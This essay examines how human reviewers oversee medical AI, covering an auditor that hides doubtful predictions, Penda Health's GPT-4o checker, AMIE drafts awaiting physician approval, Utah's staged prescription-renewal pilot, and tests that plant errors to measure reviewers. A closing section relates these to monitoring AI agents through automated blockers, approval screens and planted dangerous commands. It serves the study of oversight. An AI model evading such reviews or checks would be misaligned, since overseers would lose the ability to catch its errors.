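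The study used clinicians' real original decisions but simulated their responses to the AI with simple rules. A simulated clinician always accepted a prediction about a patient who was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted 20% of predictions about other patients. The clinician changed a decision only if the AI rated the patient as sicker than the clinician had.

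The table gives the AUC for each combination. The ranges in the last column cover three versions of the auditor.

| | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician sees every prediction | Auditor hides doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
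| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

At triage, where the AI was better than the clinicians, hiding its predictions lost most of its benefit. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, the auditor prevented most of the damage the AI would have done, but the hospital in Boston would have done better still by never showing its clinicians the discharge model's predictions. Clinicians with an auditor beat both clinicians alone and the AI alone only at discharge in Nashville, and the gain was small. A hospital therefore has to find out whether its clinicians or the AI are better at a task before it can decide whether an auditor is worthwhile.

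The simulation also leaves out the error in the headache example, because its clinicians never accepted a milder grade from the AI. It therefore can't show whether hiding false reassurance would protect patients. Real clinicians would also notice that some predictions were missing. Brown and colleagues warn that people who learn that the system hides its doubtful predictions may trust the remaining ones too much.

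An auditor takes little of the clinician's time, although one version requires the clinician to first record their own assessment, which the auditor uses as an input. The hospital also has to keep the auditor up to date, because if the AI or the patient population changes, an outdated auditor may hide good predictions and show bad ones.

### Software that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, the clinician works first and an AI checks the work. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. When a clinical officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, a tool named AI Consult sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow puts a bell on the screen that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that clinicians must acknowledge,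 but they can still leave the decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians. Outside physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors.

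| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

The first-month figures for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. During that month, clinicians left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, where the tool ran silently. Penda then coached its clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them and told each one how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with others'. The rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%. Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable, so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

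Rewarding clinicians for resolving warnings is risky because it rewards agreement with the software. Red warnings were informative, since the outside physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last colour for the diagnosis was red, compared with 21% where it was green. But more than half of the red cases had no diagnostic error and some of the green ones did, so a clinician who always followed the colours would make some avoidable mistakes.

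The tool also interrupted clinicians often. Its first response to at least one part of the record was red in 45% of visits at the start of the study and 35% at the end. The rate did not fall this way in the comparison group, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some errors before the software pointed them out. This is encouraging after the colonoscopy study, although clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the software would not flag. The outside physicians saw only the notes, which were longer with the tool, so better record-keeping may explain some of the improvement. Physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

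Errors were still common with the tool. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later tested whether patients did better with the tool. Their randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes more highly with the tool.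 The extra time had nearly disappeared, with a median consultation of 11 minutes in both groups.

The trial also included an audit of 1,000 red alerts. Experts judged the software's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Although the experts approved of most of the advice, they thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians ignored the advice in at most 232 of those, so they followed at least some of it in 484 or more.

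Individual patients can still benefit from the tool. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without it she would have sent home an infant who turned out to have a heart defect. But in the first month of the 2025 study, another infant died after the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. The alerts did not always appear on the screen at that time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

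### A draft that waits for a physician

Google's researchers had their chatbot, AMIE, do the slowest part of a consultation and left the decision to a physician. AMIE takes the patient's history by text, while a separate program checks each message and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or personal medical advice. AMIE then writes a summary with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

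In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested the arrangement with actors who played patients in 60 cases. For comparison, two groups of clinicians interviewed the same actors under the same rules. The physicians who reviewed the drafts didn't know whether a person or AMIE had written them.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
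|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 17% | 20% |
| Final result rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The reviewers' edits made AMIE's diagnoses better in 4 of the 60 cases and worse in 13. This fits other research in which review helps less as the system gets stronger. Other explanations are more charitable to the reviewers. A very good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than to get better, the reviewers had no training in this unusual task, and the independent raters may have wanted different things from a note than the reviewers did.

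Reviewers did better at other tasks. They consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its follow-up plans. A hospital using this arrangement might therefore ask physicians to check the facts against the transcript and the plan against local practice, and to change the diagnosis only when they have a specific reason.

Reviewing a case took about 60% as long as physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. If that held in practice, a physician could review about 17 cases in the time 10 consultations take. Reviewers found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

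The weak point of this arrangement is information that never reaches the reviewer. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs that the case writers considered important, more than either group of clinicians. But if it didn't ask the woman with the headache about a stiff neck, the physician would have to notice the omission in a long transcript, and nobody would see her wince. The reviewers couldn't question the patient directly, and some said in interviews that they wanted more ways to do so.

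Supervising the conversation as it happens would solve part of this problem. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. The practitioner can take over the conversation, but has to be available whenever patients are.

### Utah's renewals, released in stages

Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions, with the most checking at the start. Since January 2026, software from Doctronic has handled requests for about 190 common drugs. It asks patients about their symptoms and other medicines, then recommends a renewal or refers the request to a clinician. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the software can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

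In the first stage, a physician must authorise every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Accounts disagree on how long this stage lasts. Medical Economics (2026) and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) report that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary from JAMA Health Forum, says the first 250 patients, as does Healthesystems. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug. Accounts of the second stage also differ. Healthesystems says physicians will retrospectively check decisions for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample.

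Even 250 cases of the same drug would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1.2%, the chance of such a clean record would be:

(1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, the record rules out only error rates above about 1.2%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. At 1.2%, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 errors. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, physicians would need to check about 3,000 cases and find no errors.

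The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every error. If they notice only three quarters of them, the true error rate could be about 1.6% even when they find no errors in 250 cases.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and 97% of the recommended renewals got approval from at least one physician. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because only the disagreements got a second review. A second physician might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first one approved.

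The Utah Department of Commerce set a stricter test for a similar pilot by another company, Legion. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail that test. However, a request for more information is much less serious than a dangerous renewal, and the state had received no reports of serious harm after about three months. Even Legion's test isn't very strict, because a system with four disagreements in 250 cases would pass, although its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 3.6%.

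Physicians also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred on clinical grounds. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more. That may be reasonable, but the cases physicians have already checked would come from an older version. If the adjustment is large, the count of checked cases should start again.

In April, the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension and said it had learned about the programme only after launch. The state refused, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This is a good answer for the first stage, but not for the later ones, when most renewals will go out before a physician sees them.

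Physicians in the pilot judge each renewal using the information the AI gathered, so they may miss the same things it does. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the health record held by the patient's usual provider. That record could show a kidney problem the patient forgot to mention.

Under the staged approach, physicians at first repeat the AI's work, and during that time the state gets little evidence of benefit. The approach has spread nevertheless. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by four companies and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

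### Testing the reviewers

In all these arrangements, someone has to know how many errors the reviewers miss. A hospital can find out by planting errors with known answers. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% range of:

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60) ≈ 0.75 ± 0.11

The true rate is therefore probably between 64% and 86%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a good reviewer from one who approves almost everything, but too wide to detect a modest decline. If the same team caught only 36 of 60 a few months later, the fall from 75% to 60% could still be due to chance. Narrowing the range to 5 points either way would take almost 300 planted errors.

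The hospital should also include correct cases in the test and count how many the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected every case would catch all 60 errors.

Planted errors have to be rare, or nurses will start looking for them and the measured catch rate will be higher than their usual one. If a hospital plants an error in one of every 200 cases, it needs 12,000 cases to plant 60. A nurse who sees 40 patients per shift would take 300 shifts to see that many cases, so the hospital can realistically measure the catch rate for a department but not for each nurse.

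Sampled audits avoid this problem because they look for errors that occurred naturally, but missed errors are scarce. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and reviewers correct 15 of the errors. An auditor who rereads 200 of the approved cases will find about one of the five that remain. A hospital can find more by sampling doubtful or high-risk cases more heavily, but it also needs to sample some that look routine. Penda's audit of 1,000 red alerts, for example, showed a lot about how clinicians respond to warnings but nothing about errors the software failed to flag.

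The two methods work best together. Planted errors give enough cases to calculate a catch rate, and audits show whether the planted errors resemble the real ones.

Planting errors in live care is hard to justify. If a hospital planted a level 3 grade for a patient with a suspected hemorrhage and the nurse accepted it, the software would have to correct the grade before the patient joined the wrong queue. If that correction failed, the patient could die because of a test she never agreed to. Even a successful correction would take some of the nurse's time from other patients. And if the software is wrong in 1% of cases and the hospital plants errors in another 1%, nurses will see about twice as many errors as the software makes and may stop trusting good advice.

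Hospitals have safer options. They can plant errors in practice cases, as the Lahore trial did, or in copies of completed charts, but people then know nothing is at stake. A silent mode like Penda's is closer to real work. The software records what it would have flagged without showing anyone, and auditors can later read the visits in which it disagreed with the clinician.

If a hospital tests its staff during live work, it should tell them in advance that tests will happen, though not when. It should use the results to fix workloads and screens rather than to punish staff. Nurses who expect punishment for each missed error can easily protect themselves by rejecting anything that looks slightly unusual.

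### Which step each arrangement repairs

Each arrangement mainly repairs one or two of the steps that a review depends on.

| Arrangement | What it repairs | Tests on agents outside medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding doubtful predictions | Independent judgement | Related tests only, of models that block risky actions |
| AI that checks the clinician | Making the error visible and getting someone to look | No close equivalent, since the human works first |
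| A draft that waits for approval | Authority and time | Yes, in experiments with approval screens |
| Staged release | Time, by concentrating it on early cases | Informal use only |
| Planted errors and audits | Learning from the result | Yes, with planted dangerous commands |

Like the auditor model, the automated reviewers that OpenAI and Anthropic tested judge another AI's output. But they block actions, while the auditor only hides advice and leaves the clinician to decide. Their good results therefore don't show that hiding an agent's doubtful suggestions would improve a person's judgement.

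Holding an action for approval has the most evidence outside medicine. Hossain and colleagues' experiment showed that the results depend heavily on the approval screen. Like AMIE's reviewers, the volunteers could judge only what the system showed them. Limiting how many requests the software escalates can give such reviewers more time for each one, if it escalates the right ones.

Users of coding agents already practise a loose form of staged release, since experienced users let Claude Code run without approval more often than new users do. But they don't set a standard the agent must meet or count its errors before they stop checking. A company could copy Utah's approach by, for example, requiring approval for an agent's first 3,000 refunds, then reviewing only a sample if it found no serious errors.

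Planted errors are much easier to use with agents than with patients, because a company can make sure the dangerous command won't run. Anthropic's test of this kind didn't make anyone more careful, but it let the company compare people directly with its automated check.
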